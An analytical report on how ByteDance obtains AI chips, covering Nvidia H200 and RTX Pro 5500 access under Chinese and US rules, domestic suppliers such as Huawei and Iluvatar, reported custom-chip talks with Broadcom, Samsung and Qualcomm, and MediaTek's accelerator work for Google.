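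The first deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Washington had cleared some Chinese firms to buy up to 100,000 each, so ByteDance had about a tenth of the maximum. Nvidia had an estimated 500,000 H200s in stock, made mainly for China, which was enough to supply the rest. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, limited deliveries by reviewing server orders one at a time.

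The location of those 10,000 chips is less clear. Goel (2026) writes that small batches had permission to enter mainland China, while The Next Web's headline, *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, casts doubt on whether they arrived there. Both articles are based on the same Financial Times report. Beijing had told companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, and ByteDance's may be split between Hong Kong and the mainland.

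In September, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a new Nvidia workstation chip, and told some companies that the government intended to authorize the purchases. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance wanted about a million because demand in China exceeded what Huawei and other domestic suppliers could provide. The original report, Qianer Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*, links the policy change to Chinese AI firms' difficulty finding enough computing power for chatbots and agents.

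Nvidia appears to plan shipments of 500,000 RTX Pro 5500s a quarter from December 2026. ByteDance's million would take two quarters' entire supply, leaving none for Alibaba or other buyers. If ByteDance got a more realistic share, deliveries would be spread over 2027, still well before MediaTek could supply a chip it has yet to design. The RTX Pro 5500 could meet ByteDance's needs until a MediaTek chip arrives, or it could weaken the case for ordering one.

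The table sets out what ByteDance may install in mainland China, on the most recent reports about each chip.

| Chip | Position in mainland data centers | Date of report |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips in older data centers | ByteDance can apparently keep using them | November 2025 |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Regulators ordered companies to cancel orders | September 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | Small batches, case by case, for training on public data | July and August 2026 |
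| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 | Ministry intends to authorize purchases | September 2026 |
| Chinese AI accelerators | Government encourages their use | May 2026 |

An intention to authorize may not lead to an authorization, and the first H200 deliveries came more than half a year after the first Chinese approvals. As of these reports, Chinese chips were almost the only supply ByteDance could count on for new inference capacity in China.

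### Nvidia chips outside mainland China

Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so engineers in Beijing can legally use H200s there over a network, but the city has limited data-center capacity. TechRepublic puts Hong Kong's installed capacity at about 581 megawatts and each H200's power draw at 700 watts. The 200,000 chips in Beijing's July ration would need 140 megawatts, or 24% of that capacity, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. If ten companies each took the 100,000 chips that Washington allowed, the chips alone would need 700 megawatts, which exceeds the city's total capacity.

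Southeast Asia has been the more important location. Chinese companies can't import Nvidia's newest chips, but they have rented time on them in data centers that other firms own. Few details about ByteDance's share of this capacity are public. Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025) reports that Zdata, whose clients include ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, was raising money in September 2025 for a site in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Bloomberg doesn't say whether ByteDance would use the site or how large it would be. In May 2026 FeedBagel wrote that ByteDance was securing computing capacity offshore, but didn't say where or how much.

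This route narrowed in November 2026, when Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider with $1 billion in revenue, $800 million of it from China, would have to raise its revenue outside China from $200 million to about $833 million to keep all its Chinese business. If it found no new customers outside China, it would have to cut its Chinese revenue to about $192 million.

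The US Commerce Department also tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips that month. On 2 December Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented computing to Chinese suppliers. Slashdot's excerpt of the story, *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026), gives an amount only for Tencent, which was considering moving as much as half. Two smaller AI developers were already affected. Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

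The new restrictions cast doubt on the $100 billion for 2027. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on 19 November that his company might lower its long-term target for data-center capacity, and its capital spending as a result. ByteDance faces the same chip shortage and has little reason to build data centers faster than it can get chips to fill them. The shortage probably also made MediaTek's chip look more valuable to ByteDance in December than in October, if US rules still allow the sale.

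### Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar CoreX

ByteDance was buying Chinese chips long before the November restrictions. Fortune (2024), citing Reuters, reported that the company planned to train a model on Huawei's Ascend 910B, which it already used for inference. Feng reported that by May 2026 ByteDance was giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, partly to reduce political risk and partly in response to Beijing's call to buy domestic semiconductors.

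ByteDance has since divided the work among its suppliers. Lv and Chen write that Huawei's Ascend chips are designed for large clusters and are the foundation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cambricon's chips handle some of the more demanding inference, and Zhikai chips from Iluvatar, a Shanghai company, serve high-volume online traffic.

Huawei may well be ByteDance's main Chinese supplier of chips for training without being its preferred supplier. Beijing reserved its scarce H200s for training, which suggests that officials thought Chinese chips were least adequate there, and TechRepublic writes that domestic alternatives still struggle with complex training.

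| Supplier | Main work for ByteDance | Reported volume in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Training in large clusters | Not reported |
| Cambricon | Mid-range to high-end inference | Not reported |
| Iluvatar CoreX | High-volume inference, some training | Tens of thousands bought; talks on 50,000 |

The two Iluvatar figures come from articles both published on 18 June. Lv and Chen wrote that ByteDance was in talks to buy 50,000 chips, a mix of Zhikai and Tiangai. Howard Liu (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, cited two people who said ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands at a favourable price. The articles may describe one deal at different stages, or a first order and a larger second one. Tens of thousands is therefore the safer figure, though the total is likely to be 50,000 or more if the talks succeeded.

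The Post's sources also said ByteDance was talking to several other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts put Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the same second tier as Iluvatar. ByteDance's engineers have to adapt their models to each additional supplier's software. A company with enough Huawei chips would have little reason to do that work, though having several suppliers gives it more bargaining power.

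The best-documented limit on Chinese output is manufacturing. Fortune reported in 2024 that Huawei had lost two years redesigning its AI chips so they could be made in China, and that production problems at SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, may have held back the 910B chip. That evidence is old, but the pressure on Chinese foundries has probably grown. In November 2026 TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers and steered them towards much older processes, according to a Reuters story quoted on Slashdot. Designers who lose access to TSMC have to turn to SMIC or its Chinese rivals, where Huawei is already a large customer.

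Packaging substrates, the bases that hold the bare silicon inside a chip's package and connect it to the circuit board, are also scarce. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Huawei's chip arm, the chip designer Hygon, ByteDance and large packaging companies were competing for supply in September. According to Wang, ByteDance was reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan ($14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030.

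That figure looks too high to cover substrates alone and may include other parts or packaging services. At an illustrative price of $300 each, $14.9 billion would buy about 50 million substrates a year, fifty times the annual volume the US brokerage assumed for MediaTek. Even a small fraction of the $14.9 billion would mean ByteDance expects to buy components directly for its own chips, which would put it in competition with its Chinese suppliers for the same substrates.

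ByteDance also competes with the rest of Chinese industry for finished chips. Fortune (2026) described a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, many of whom were evaluating accelerators from Hygon and Cambricon. Together, smaller buyers give Chinese chipmakers a reason not to depend on one large customer that expects discounts.

### Would Beijing discourage a Taiwanese-designed chip?

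There is no direct evidence of how Chinese regulators would treat an AI accelerator from MediaTek. 杨's Chinese-language summary of the October story covers US export rules but not the Chinese government's view. That view can only be inferred from how officials have treated other chips, and those precedents are mixed.

The known restrictions have targeted American products. The 2025 orders concerned Nvidia's chips, and Catenaa describes the campaign as an effort to reduce reliance on US technology. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* refers in its headline to a ban on GPUs and TPUs from US manufacturers. Read narrowly, these measures do not cover a Taiwanese design. ByteDance could also argue that the chip is partly Chinese if its own engineers wrote the logic and MediaTek did only the physical design and supply.

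Chinese regulators could accept Beijing's claim that Taiwan is part of China and still decide that a chip designed there competes with Huawei's. Officials treat an H200 in Hong Kong differently from one on the mainland, even though Hong Kong is under Chinese rule.

The strongest evidence against MediaTek is the July condition that left inference to Chinese processors. The condition applied only to H200 purchases, but it shows that officials wanted to protect the inference market, and the US brokerage expects MediaTek's chip for ByteDance to be an inference chip. MediaTek also has closer ties than before to Nvidia, which announced a $3.5 billion investment in it in September, according to 杨. Regulators who worry about American influence over Chinese data centers may notice that.

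Beijing's treatment of the RTX Pro 5500 is the best precedent in MediaTek's favour. The ministry signalled approval of the American chip once computing power ran short, even though Beijing had told companies to cancel orders for a similar one a year earlier. If officials will let ByteDance import a million Nvidia chips during a shortage, they would struggle to justify refusing Taiwanese chips. They would more likely ration them, perhaps with a matching quota of Chinese chips, as they considered for the H200.

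The brokerage expects volume production in early 2029. By then, Chinese foundries may be making far more AI chips, and Beijing may have less reason to make exceptions. ByteDance would have to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to the design before knowing which policy will apply. It could reduce that risk by putting the chips in data centers outside mainland China, where Beijing has so far been more permissive.

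## ByteDance's custom-chip projects with Broadcom, Samsung and Qualcomm

Before MediaTek, reporters had linked at least three companies to ByteDance's efforts to obtain custom chips: Broadcom in 2024, Samsung in February 2026 and Qualcomm from May 2026. None of the chips under negotiation in those reports is publicly known to have reached ByteDance's data centers, although some of the target dates have yet to pass.

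ByteDance also employs its own chip designers. It began hiring them in earnest in 2022 or earlier, according to Mo and colleagues. By June 2024 its website listed hundreds of semiconductor jobs, including 15 for custom-chip designers, and the company was poaching top people from other Chinese AI chip firms, according to a Reuters story carried by The Edge Malaysia. ByteDance has never publicly disclosed the team's progress, as Chen points out, so outsiders can't easily judge its abilities. Four years of hiring and two separate reports of designs that ByteDance had completed itself make it hard to believe the suggestion in Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance is reportedly developing its own custom AI CPUs* that the company has no design teams. Its engineers can probably write a chip's logic but need help with the physical design and with getting a place in a foundry's schedule.

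### Broadcom and the 5-nanometre chip

Broadcom, a US chip company, was selling ByteDance networking equipment before anyone reported that the two companies were discussing AI chips. ByteDance had bought Broadcom's Tomahawk chips, which direct traffic between servers, and its Bailly switches for AI clusters. Broadcom also helps other companies design custom AI chips, including Google's TPU.

On 24 June 2024 Reuters reported that ByteDance and Broadcom were working on a custom 5-nanometre AI processor. The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer processes that fit more transistors into the same area. Two unnamed people told Reuters that TSMC would manufacture the chip and that it would comply with US export restrictions. They expected it to cut ByteDance's costs and make its chip supply more stable. One of them said design work was well under way but tape-out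 had not started, and did not expect TSMC to begin manufacturing that year. ByteDance and Broadcom did not respond to Reuters, and TSMC declined to comment.

Bloomberg's more cautious report from the same day, *TikTok-owner ByteDance is talking with U.S. tech firm Broadcom* (Huang, 2024), cited one person who said the companies had discussed a 5-nanometre chip but had not reached a deal. Both accounts could be accurate, because engineers sometimes start work under a preliminary agreement while lawyers are still negotiating the main one.

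Huang's source also said that Broadcom already supplied an older, 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. In March 2024, Broadcom had told investors that it had a new, unnamed AI accelerator customer and would ship to that customer within months. If that customer was ByteDance, the product was probably the 7-nanometre chip. It can't have been the 5-nanometre chip, which had not reached tape-out by June.

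By September 2024, ByteDance had designed two new chips and aimed to mass-produce them with TSMC by 2026, according to two people with direct knowledge cited by The Information. Tom's Hardware's summary of that story, *TikTok owner ByteDance taps TSMC to make its own AI GPUs*, adds that one chip was for training and the other for inference, and that Broadcom was likely to design them. The two accounts credit different companies with the design, but they are compatible if ByteDance wrote the logic and Broadcom was to turn it into a layout that TSMC could manufacture.

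The Broadcom project seems to have stopped in 2025, but the evidence is poor. TweakTown's *ByteDance's custom chip made by Broadcom has been canceled* relies on posts by Jukanlosreve, an X account that passes on chip-industry news. According to the posts, the US had begun to treat designs with high-bandwidth memory as AI chips and to control them more tightly. The account also reported that Chinese companies' orders for TSMC's CoWoS packaging had been falling for months and that the ByteDance project had been suspended. The posts include the phrase "we believe", which suggests that the account was copying an analyst's note.

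TweakTown's headline calls the project cancelled, while its source post described a suspension. The headline also says the cancellation would cost Broadcom $2–3 billion, but the post linked that loss to the "TikTok ban", the US law that threatened to shut TikTok down unless ByteDance sold its American business.

The posts also contain the only hint of the project's possible size. According to them, SK hynix, a South Korean memory maker, was discussing supplying 20,000 to 30,000 units of high-bandwidth memory a month for Broadcom's custom chips. If a unit is one memory stack and each chip used four (an illustrative number), this would be enough for 60,000 to 90,000 chips a year, close to the 100,000 that ByteDance later planned for its own inference chip. The estimate is very rough because the posts don't specify how much of the memory was for ByteDance.

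If the project did stop, ByteDance apparently remained a Broadcom customer. In September 2025, Counterpoint Research's *Custom XPUs Driving Broadcom's Growth into 2026 and Beyond* (2025) listed Google, Meta and ByteDance as the companies believed to be Broadcom's three existing customers for custom AI chips. In March 2026, CNBC included ByteDance in a list of six customers, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Eyes $100B AI Chip Revenue in 2027* (2026). CNBC named Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as customers and described Fujitsu and ByteDance as "likely" ones.

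Broadcom has not confirmed this. On its earnings call in early 2026, which VectorShift (2026) transcribed, it discussed Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI by name but referred to the remaining two customers only as "customers four and five". It expected strong shipments to them in 2026 and more than twice as many in 2027. If ByteDance is one of the two, it is either still buying the 7-nanometre chip or has a newer one that no reporter has described. It would be odd for sales of a chip already in service in 2024 to double in 2027, but Broadcom gave one forecast for both customers, so the other could account for the growth.

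ByteDance has therefore probably not received the 5-nanometre AI processor, at least not through Broadcom. The analysts who still count ByteDance as a Broadcom customer may know of current work between the two companies, or they may be repeating a list that was right in 2024.

### Samsung and SeedChip

In February 2026, Mo and colleagues reported that ByteDance was developing an inference chip codenamed SeedChip and was negotiating with Samsung to make it. Two people told them about the talks and the plan to have samples by the end of March. One of those people and a third person gave the figure of at least 100,000 units in 2026. Only one source mentioned 350,000 units, and gave no date for reaching it.

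The story mentions no design partner for SeedChip, so ByteDance was apparently dealing directly with Samsung, the foundry. ByteDance would then avoid paying a partner's profit margin but would have to find its own memory. Samsung, unlike TSMC, makes memory as well as other companies' chips. The talks covered access to Samsung's memory supplies, which one source said made the deal particularly attractive.

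ByteDance also denied the story. A spokesperson told Reuters that the information about its in-house chip project was inaccurate but did not elaborate, and Samsung declined to comment. The denial deserves some weight because ByteDance did not respond to the Broadcom and Qualcomm stories. However, it is vague enough to be true if only the foundry, the date or the number of chips were wrong, and its reference to "ByteDance's in-house chip project" suggests that the project exists.

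The March date for samples is the least certain part of the story. A foundry needs roughly three months to process a batch of advanced wafers, so ByteDance would have had to send in the design around the start of January to get samples by the end of March. Yet it was still negotiating over manufacturing in February. Either Samsung agreed to make a trial batch before settling the terms for volume production, which is fairly common, or the date was too optimistic.

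There seems to be no public report that the samples arrived. The latest news of SeedChip comes from Tom's Hardware, which still expected tape-out and mass production in 2026 when it published its article on the CPUs around the end of May. Samples come after tape-out, so if the design had not taped out by late May, ByteDance had missed its March date by at least two months. It would also have been very unlikely to make 100,000 chips by the end of December, because MediaTek's accelerator for Google needed at least five months to get from tape-out to production, and five months from the start of June would leave only November and December.

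The Tom's Hardware article is not reliable, though. It names TSMC as ByteDance's partner on SeedChip and mentions Samsung only as a supplier of high-bandwidth memory. It also cites Reuters for the claim that ByteDance's new CPU was inspired by the inference chips of Groq, an American startup, but the Reuters story mentions Groq only in a passage about Nvidia. Tom's Hardware may have confused the CPU with a different inference chip. In the same passage, it cites The Information for a partnership between ByteDance and InnoStar, a Chinese memory startup in which ByteDance has invested, that could reduce the need for high-bandwidth memory. If that partnership concerns SeedChip, Samsung's memory would be less attractive to ByteDance than it was in February.

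SeedChip could also be a continuation of the Broadcom work. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung may make AI chips for the firm behind TikTok*, reads the Reuters story this way and describes a Broadcom chip that ByteDance had decided to move from TSMC to Samsung. Mo and colleagues mention the Broadcom talks only as background and don't connect them to SeedChip, so Shaik seems to have inferred the link. It is reasonable to think the logic design carried over, because The Information had already described an inference chip due for production by 2026. But ByteDance or a partner would have had to redo much of the physical design for Samsung's process, and there is no evidence that Broadcom took part.

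Even on the original schedule, ByteDance would have been behind Chinese rivals. Alibaba unveiled its Zhenwu AI chip in January 2026, and Baidu was already selling its own chips to outside customers. ByteDance also planned to buy Nvidia chips alongside SeedChip. One of the Reuters sources said the two together would account for more than half of a 160-billion-yuan AI procurement budget.

### Qualcomm: an agreement in May, talks in June

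Like MediaTek, Qualcomm designs smartphone chips and wants to sell to data centers. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said in April 2026 that the company was working with customers on CPUs, inference accelerators and custom chips.

On 26 May, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had reached a deal to supply ByteDance with millions of custom chips to support its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Qualcomm would also help turn a chip that ByteDance had already designed into one ready for production, according to Singh in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*. Bloomberg got this second part from a separate source, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, Qualcomm declined to comment to Bloomberg, and ByteDance did not reply.

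The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* presents the agreement as settled and projects that deliveries will increase through 2026 and 2027, but gives no source for those dates. Like the other accounts, it says the chips would stay under the US performance limits.

Four weeks later, Reuters's own reporting made the deal look much less certain. Four people said Qualcomm was in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance. Constantin (2026), in *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance*, writes that the companies had signed nothing and that three of the sources stressed how uncertain the outcome was. It was unclear whether the talks would even lead to a finished design. A Thai summary of the story, InfoQuest's *Qualcomm เจรจาออกแบบชิปเฉพาะให้ ByteDance* (2026), adds that ByteDance might also be considering other partners.

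Reuters and Bloomberg were probably describing much the same negotiations, which were at an earlier stage than Bloomberg's sources had suggested. Both stories describe ByteDance as one of the first customers of Qualcomm's new custom-chip business. If ByteDance had already ordered millions of chips in May, it would have been one of those customers whether or not the June talks succeeded. The stories might still concern different chips. Bloomberg's was mainly about buying chips and Reuters' was about paying for design work, so ByteDance could have agreed on one while still negotiating the other.

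In its October story about the MediaTek deal, Bloomberg wrote that ByteDance had already struck a similar deal with Qualcomm. Unless its reporters had learned something new, they were repeating their May report, which Reuters had since partly contradicted.

Qualcomm's revenue forecast is another reason for caution. In late June the company expected $5 billion from data-center chips in its 2027 fiscal year, including $1 billion from custom-chip customers, according to TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Eyes Next-Gen In-House CPU for 2H27 Mass Production* (2026). That fiscal year ends in September 2027, well into the period in which The Next Web expected deliveries to increase. Even if ByteDance accounted for the whole $1 billion, the forecast would leave room for only a low price per chip:

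| Chips delivered to ByteDance in fiscal 2027 | Highest average price that fits $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | $10,000 |
| 500,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 2,000,000 | $500 |

The US brokerage that forecast MediaTek's revenue assumed $20,000 to $25,000 per chip. Millions of Qualcomm chips at a price near that would bring in many times Qualcomm's entire data-center forecast. Several things could explain the gap. Qualcomm may deliver most of the chips after September 2027, count them as accelerators instead of custom chips, or book only a fee. It may also have left ByteDance out of the forecast because the deal was unsigned or politically risky. Another possibility is that the chips are small and cheap.

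A video processor would fit the last explanation. One of the Reuters sources said the talks involved video processing units, with mass production planned by the end of 2026. These chips compress uploaded videos and convert them into formats for different screens and connections. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an enormous and steady amount of this work, and a chip that does it well can be much simpler than one that runs large language models. Such a chip would free some of ByteDance's general servers but do little about its shortage of AI accelerators.

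Most of the work on the chip must already have been complete, because a chip started in June cannot reach mass production by the year-end target. In May, Bloomberg had described a finished ByteDance design that needed help to reach production. That design may have been the video processor.

SeedChip is the other candidate. Its design should have been complete before the March sample date, and if the Samsung talks had failed, ByteDance would have needed another company to take it to a foundry. Qualcomm could do that, since it already buys wafers from TSMC and other foundries. However, no report connects SeedChip with Qualcomm, and the production date in the Reuters story fits the video processor better.

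Three of the Reuters sources said the chips would draw partly on technology from AlphaWave Semi, which Qualcomm had bought for about $2.4 billion. AlphaWave specialises in high-speed connections, including the circuits that carry data between chips. ByteDance would therefore get tested circuit designs as well as access to Qualcomm's engineers and foundry contracts.

### Qualcomm's Dragonfly chips for China

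Dragonfly is Qualcomm's brand for data-center chips. In late June Qualcomm announced that Meta would adopt the Dragonfly C1000, a CPU, and that Qualcomm was developing custom chips for two other, unnamed large cloud companies. *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) reported on 25 June that Qualcomm would also offer a Dragonfly range for China, including AI accelerators with performance reduced to comply with US export limits.

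A chip that Qualcomm sells to any Chinese buyer is not a custom chip by the definition used here. ByteDance could buy one without paying for a design, and perhaps sooner, but it would have to adapt its software to a product that its competitors could also buy. James doesn't connect the range with ByteDance. Bloomberg's "millions" might still include some of these accelerators, because journalists often call any AI chip that isn't a GPU an ASIC.

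Demand for the range is uncertain. James writes that Chinese buyers are being "nudged" towards Huawei and Cambricon, which sell AI chips that no US rule can cut off directly. Qualcomm would be offering weakened American chips to companies whose government prefers them to buy Chinese ones. Its chances of selling them would be better while Chinese chips remain scarce.

### ByteDance's own CPU

AI agents have increased the need for both CPUs and AI accelerators. When an agent searches the web, runs a program or passes a task to another agent, CPUs do most of the coordination while accelerators run the model.

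On 28 May, two days after Bloomberg's Qualcomm story, Mo and Potkin reported for Reuters that ByteDance was developing its own CPUs. Their three sources said it was working on two versions, one using the instruction set of Arm, a British company that licenses its designs, and the other using RISC-V, an open-source alternative. An instruction set is the list of commands a processor understands, and software has to be compiled for it. Developing both versions is expensive, but it lets ByteDance compare them before it pays for a large production run.

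ByteDance buys its server CPUs from Intel and AMD, which had raised prices by 10% to 35% from one quarter to the next, two of the sources said. Intel had also warned Chinese customers that delivery might take up to six months.

Mo and Potkin reported that ByteDance had approached several outside companies for help with the CPU's design and with foundry capacity. A month later, Chen identified Qualcomm as one of them. ByteDance aimed to finish a new CPU design by early 2027 and mass-produce it in the second half of that year, and one source said urgent demand might bring the tape-out forward. Chen describes Qualcomm as already collaborating with ByteDance on the CPU, but TrendForce, summarizing Chen's article, mentions only discussions.

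One of Chen's sources said ByteDance had been using an early version of the CPU since late 2025. Mo and Potkin's first source had called the project early-stage, but the two accounts could both be right if ByteDance already had a modest first chip and was only starting on its successor. Chen doesn't say how many of the early chips were made or who made them, so the early version may have been a small trial.

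Later coverage confused the CPU with an AI accelerator. *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026) presents ByteDance's project as a rival to Nvidia that could be ready within months, with Qualcomm helping to secure foundry capacity. Qualcomm's help matches Chen's account of the CPU. A CPU would reduce ByteDance's dependence on Intel and AMD but have little effect on its need for Nvidia's GPUs.

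### One Qualcomm project or several?

The reports describe at least two separate ByteDance chips. The video processor was due in production by the end of 2026, and the new CPU will not have a finished design until about then or early 2027. Nor can the new CPU be the completed design in Bloomberg's May story. The other reports may overlap:

| Work reported with Qualcomm | Who designs the chip | Target for production | Status when reported |
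|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of AI chips for agents | Unclear, probably Qualcomm | Increasing through 2026 and 2027 | Deal reached, according to Bloomberg |
| Chip that ByteDance had already designed | ByteDance, with Qualcomm preparing it for production | Not reported | Part of the same deal, from a separate source |
| Design services, including a video processor | Qualcomm, partly with AlphaWave technology | End of 2026 | In talks, nothing signed |
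| New CPU | ByteDance, with help from Qualcomm | Second half of 2027 | Collaborating or in discussions |

There are most likely three chips: an AI chip for agents, a video processor that is also the completed design, and the CPU. The agent chip would be separate from the video processor because agents work mainly with text and code. This count depends on Bloomberg's description of what the chips are for, and there may be only two if its sources were mistaken about that.

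Qualcomm and ByteDance may have a general agreement to work together and a separate contract for each chip, which would make their relationship easy to misreport. Someone who knows about the general agreement could truthfully tell Bloomberg that there was a deal, while someone negotiating one of the contracts could tell Reuters that nothing had been signed.

In September Qualcomm gained a much larger customer, Amazon, which committed to buy up to $60 billion of hardware through 2036, according to *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips* (Lilly, 2026). Spread over ten years, that would be up to $6 billion a year, more than Qualcomm had forecast for all its data-center chips in fiscal 2027. Amazon may be one of the two unnamed cloud companies from June. ByteDance could be the other, but the reports don't confirm this.

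Amazon's order may have made Qualcomm less useful to ByteDance, since the two customers need the same engineers, wafers and packaging. ByteDance already had a reason to look for a second partner, because Qualcomm is American and the US government can directly restrict its work for Chinese customers. The MediaTek talks became public five weeks after the Amazon deal, but they may have started much earlier, given InfoQuest's remark in June about other partners.

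According to the Taiwanese accounts, MediaTek's role is to do the back-end design and then handle manufacturing, much as Bloomberg's sources described Qualcomm's work on the completed ByteDance chip. ByteDance could be hiring MediaTek for a later generation, for a different chip, or as a replacement for Qualcomm. A later generation would fit the brokerage's forecast, which puts volume production only in early 2029, after all the dates reported for the Qualcomm chips.

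### How often reported talks led to chips in use

| | Broadcom | Samsung | Qualcomm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip** | 5-nanometre AI processor; later, one training and one inference chip | SeedChip, for inference | AI chips for agents, a video processor and a CPU |
| **Division of labour** | ByteDance and Broadcom share the design | ByteDance designs, Samsung manufactures and may supply memory | Qualcomm designs some chips and prepares ByteDance's own for production |
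| **Foundry** | TSMC | Samsung, under negotiation | Not confirmed; Bloomberg mentioned TSMC |
| **Volume** | Not reported | At least 100,000 in 2026, later up to 350,000 | Millions of AI chips; no figure for the others |
| **Timetable** | Mass production by 2026 | Samples by end of March 2026 | Video processor by end of 2026, CPU in second half of 2027 |
| **First reports** | Reuters and Bloomberg, June 2024 | Reuters, February 2026 | Bloomberg, May 2026; Reuters and the South China Morning Post, June 2026 |
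| **ByteDance's response** | None | Called the information inaccurate | None |
| **Known result** | Reportedly suspended in 2025 | No report of samples or production | No report of deliveries |

None of these reported negotiations has yet led to a chip that ByteDance is known to use. Only the Broadcom project is old enough to count as a probable failure. SeedChip and the video processor had production targets for 2026, and ByteDance could meet either without announcing it. The new CPU is not due until 2027.

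ByteDance reportedly uses two other custom chips, Broadcom's 7-nanometre processor and the early version of its own CPU. Each claim comes from one unnamed person, and both chips were already in use when reporters first mentioned them. Leaks about negotiations may therefore understate the progress of ByteDance's chip programme, since the company can install chips in its own servers without a launch or outside customers who might talk about them.

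The Broadcom project is still a bad precedent for the MediaTek deal. If TweakTown's source is right, a change in US controls stopped it within about a year of the first reports, even though ByteDance and Broadcom had planned to comply with the rules. MediaTek's chip would face the same risk until at least early 2029. A foundry can also interrupt a project at short notice, as TSMC's suspension of some advanced Chinese orders in November 2026 shows. That suspension could already affect the Qualcomm chips if TSMC is to make them.

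## MediaTek's AI accelerator for Google

MediaTek has delivered one AI accelerator so far, a chip for Google that began shipping in September 2026. The project is the best available test of whether MediaTek could deliver one to ByteDance. Public evidence suggests it has gone well, but MediaTek may have done less of the design work than ByteDance would need from it, and Google will compete with any new customer for the same scarce parts.

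### What MediaTek does on the TPU

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are custom AI chips that the company has used in its data centers since 2015 and also rents out through its cloud business. The main part of each TPU is a grid of small multiplying circuits. Each circuit passes numbers to its neighbours, so the chip can fetch a number from memory once and use it many times. This saves power, because fetching a number takes far more energy than multiplying it. Google connects thousands of TPUs to work on a single model, so it needs very fast links between chips.

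MediaTek's best-documented contribution is to those links. Peddie writes that MediaTek designs the communication die in Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, and supplies it as licensed intellectual property. A large accelerator combines several dies, or single pieces of silicon, in one package, and the communication die holds the SerDes circuits.

The chip that started shipping in September is probably from the generation after Ironwood, which Google's cloud customers could already use in late 2025. On MediaTek's April 2026 earnings call, Sunny Lin of UBS linked the project to products the customer had announced a week earlier, and inferred that MediaTek's chip was for training. Tsai didn't confirm this, but said there were two chips and both could do the job.

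Broadcom, Google's longer-standing TPU partner, probably works on the other chip. A JPMorgan analyst said on the same call that MediaTek's "bigger competitor," almost certainly Broadcom, had signed a five-year deal with the customer. The companies have not published how they divide the work, so parts of the table are inference.

| Part of the work | Company | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and software | Google | Strong, since Google has run the TPU programme for a decade |
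| Communication die | MediaTek | Good for Ironwood; analysts assume the same for the next chip |
| Computing dies | Google, perhaps with a partner | Weak |
| Ordering and delivering MediaTek's version | MediaTek | Good, since MediaTek expects billions in revenue from it |
| Making the wafers | TSMC | Good, since Tsai calls TSMC MediaTek's most important partner |

The uncertainty about the computing dies matters for ByteDance. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked in April whether MediaTek could do more than the input/output die on its next project, which implies he thought the company had done only that die on the first. Tsai declined to discuss the customer's architecture but said MediaTek was adding more value in silicon and packaging.

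If Lu was right, Google's chip has tested MediaTek's interface circuits and supply chain, but not its ability to lay out a large computing die. ByteDance would reportedly want MediaTek to do the back-end design for its whole chip. MediaTek has relevant experience laying out complete smartphone processors on TSMC's newest processes, but a data-center die is much larger and uses far more power.

### From first report to first shipment

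The Information reported in March 2025 that Google was preparing to work with MediaTek on TPUs to be made in 2026. That October, MediaTek's Tsai told analysts that the project had been well executed and would bring in revenue in 2026, according to Reuters. In July 2026, MediaTek still expected production to begin in the fourth quarter. The September shipments were therefore slightly early, and MediaTek has announced no delay to this chip.

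The table compares the project with MediaTek's second accelerator, using the stages described earlier. The second chip's tape-out target comes from a Goldman Sachs conference quoted in Wccftech's *MediaTek Says Intel & TSMC Are Crucial Partners For Packaging*.

| Stage | First accelerator | Second accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest public mention | March 2025 | October 2025 |
| Design under way | Date unknown | April 2026 |
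| Tape-out | By 30 April 2026 | Target: fourth quarter of 2026 |
| First shipments or start of mass production | September 2026 | Target: fourth quarter of 2027 |
| High-volume production | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Target: first quarter of 2028 |

The step from tape-out to shipment took at least the five months between 30 April and September, and almost certainly longer, because each batch of wafers takes about three months and MediaTek would normally have tested samples from one batch before shipping chips from another. The year that MediaTek has allowed for its second accelerator is a better guide to how long this step takes.

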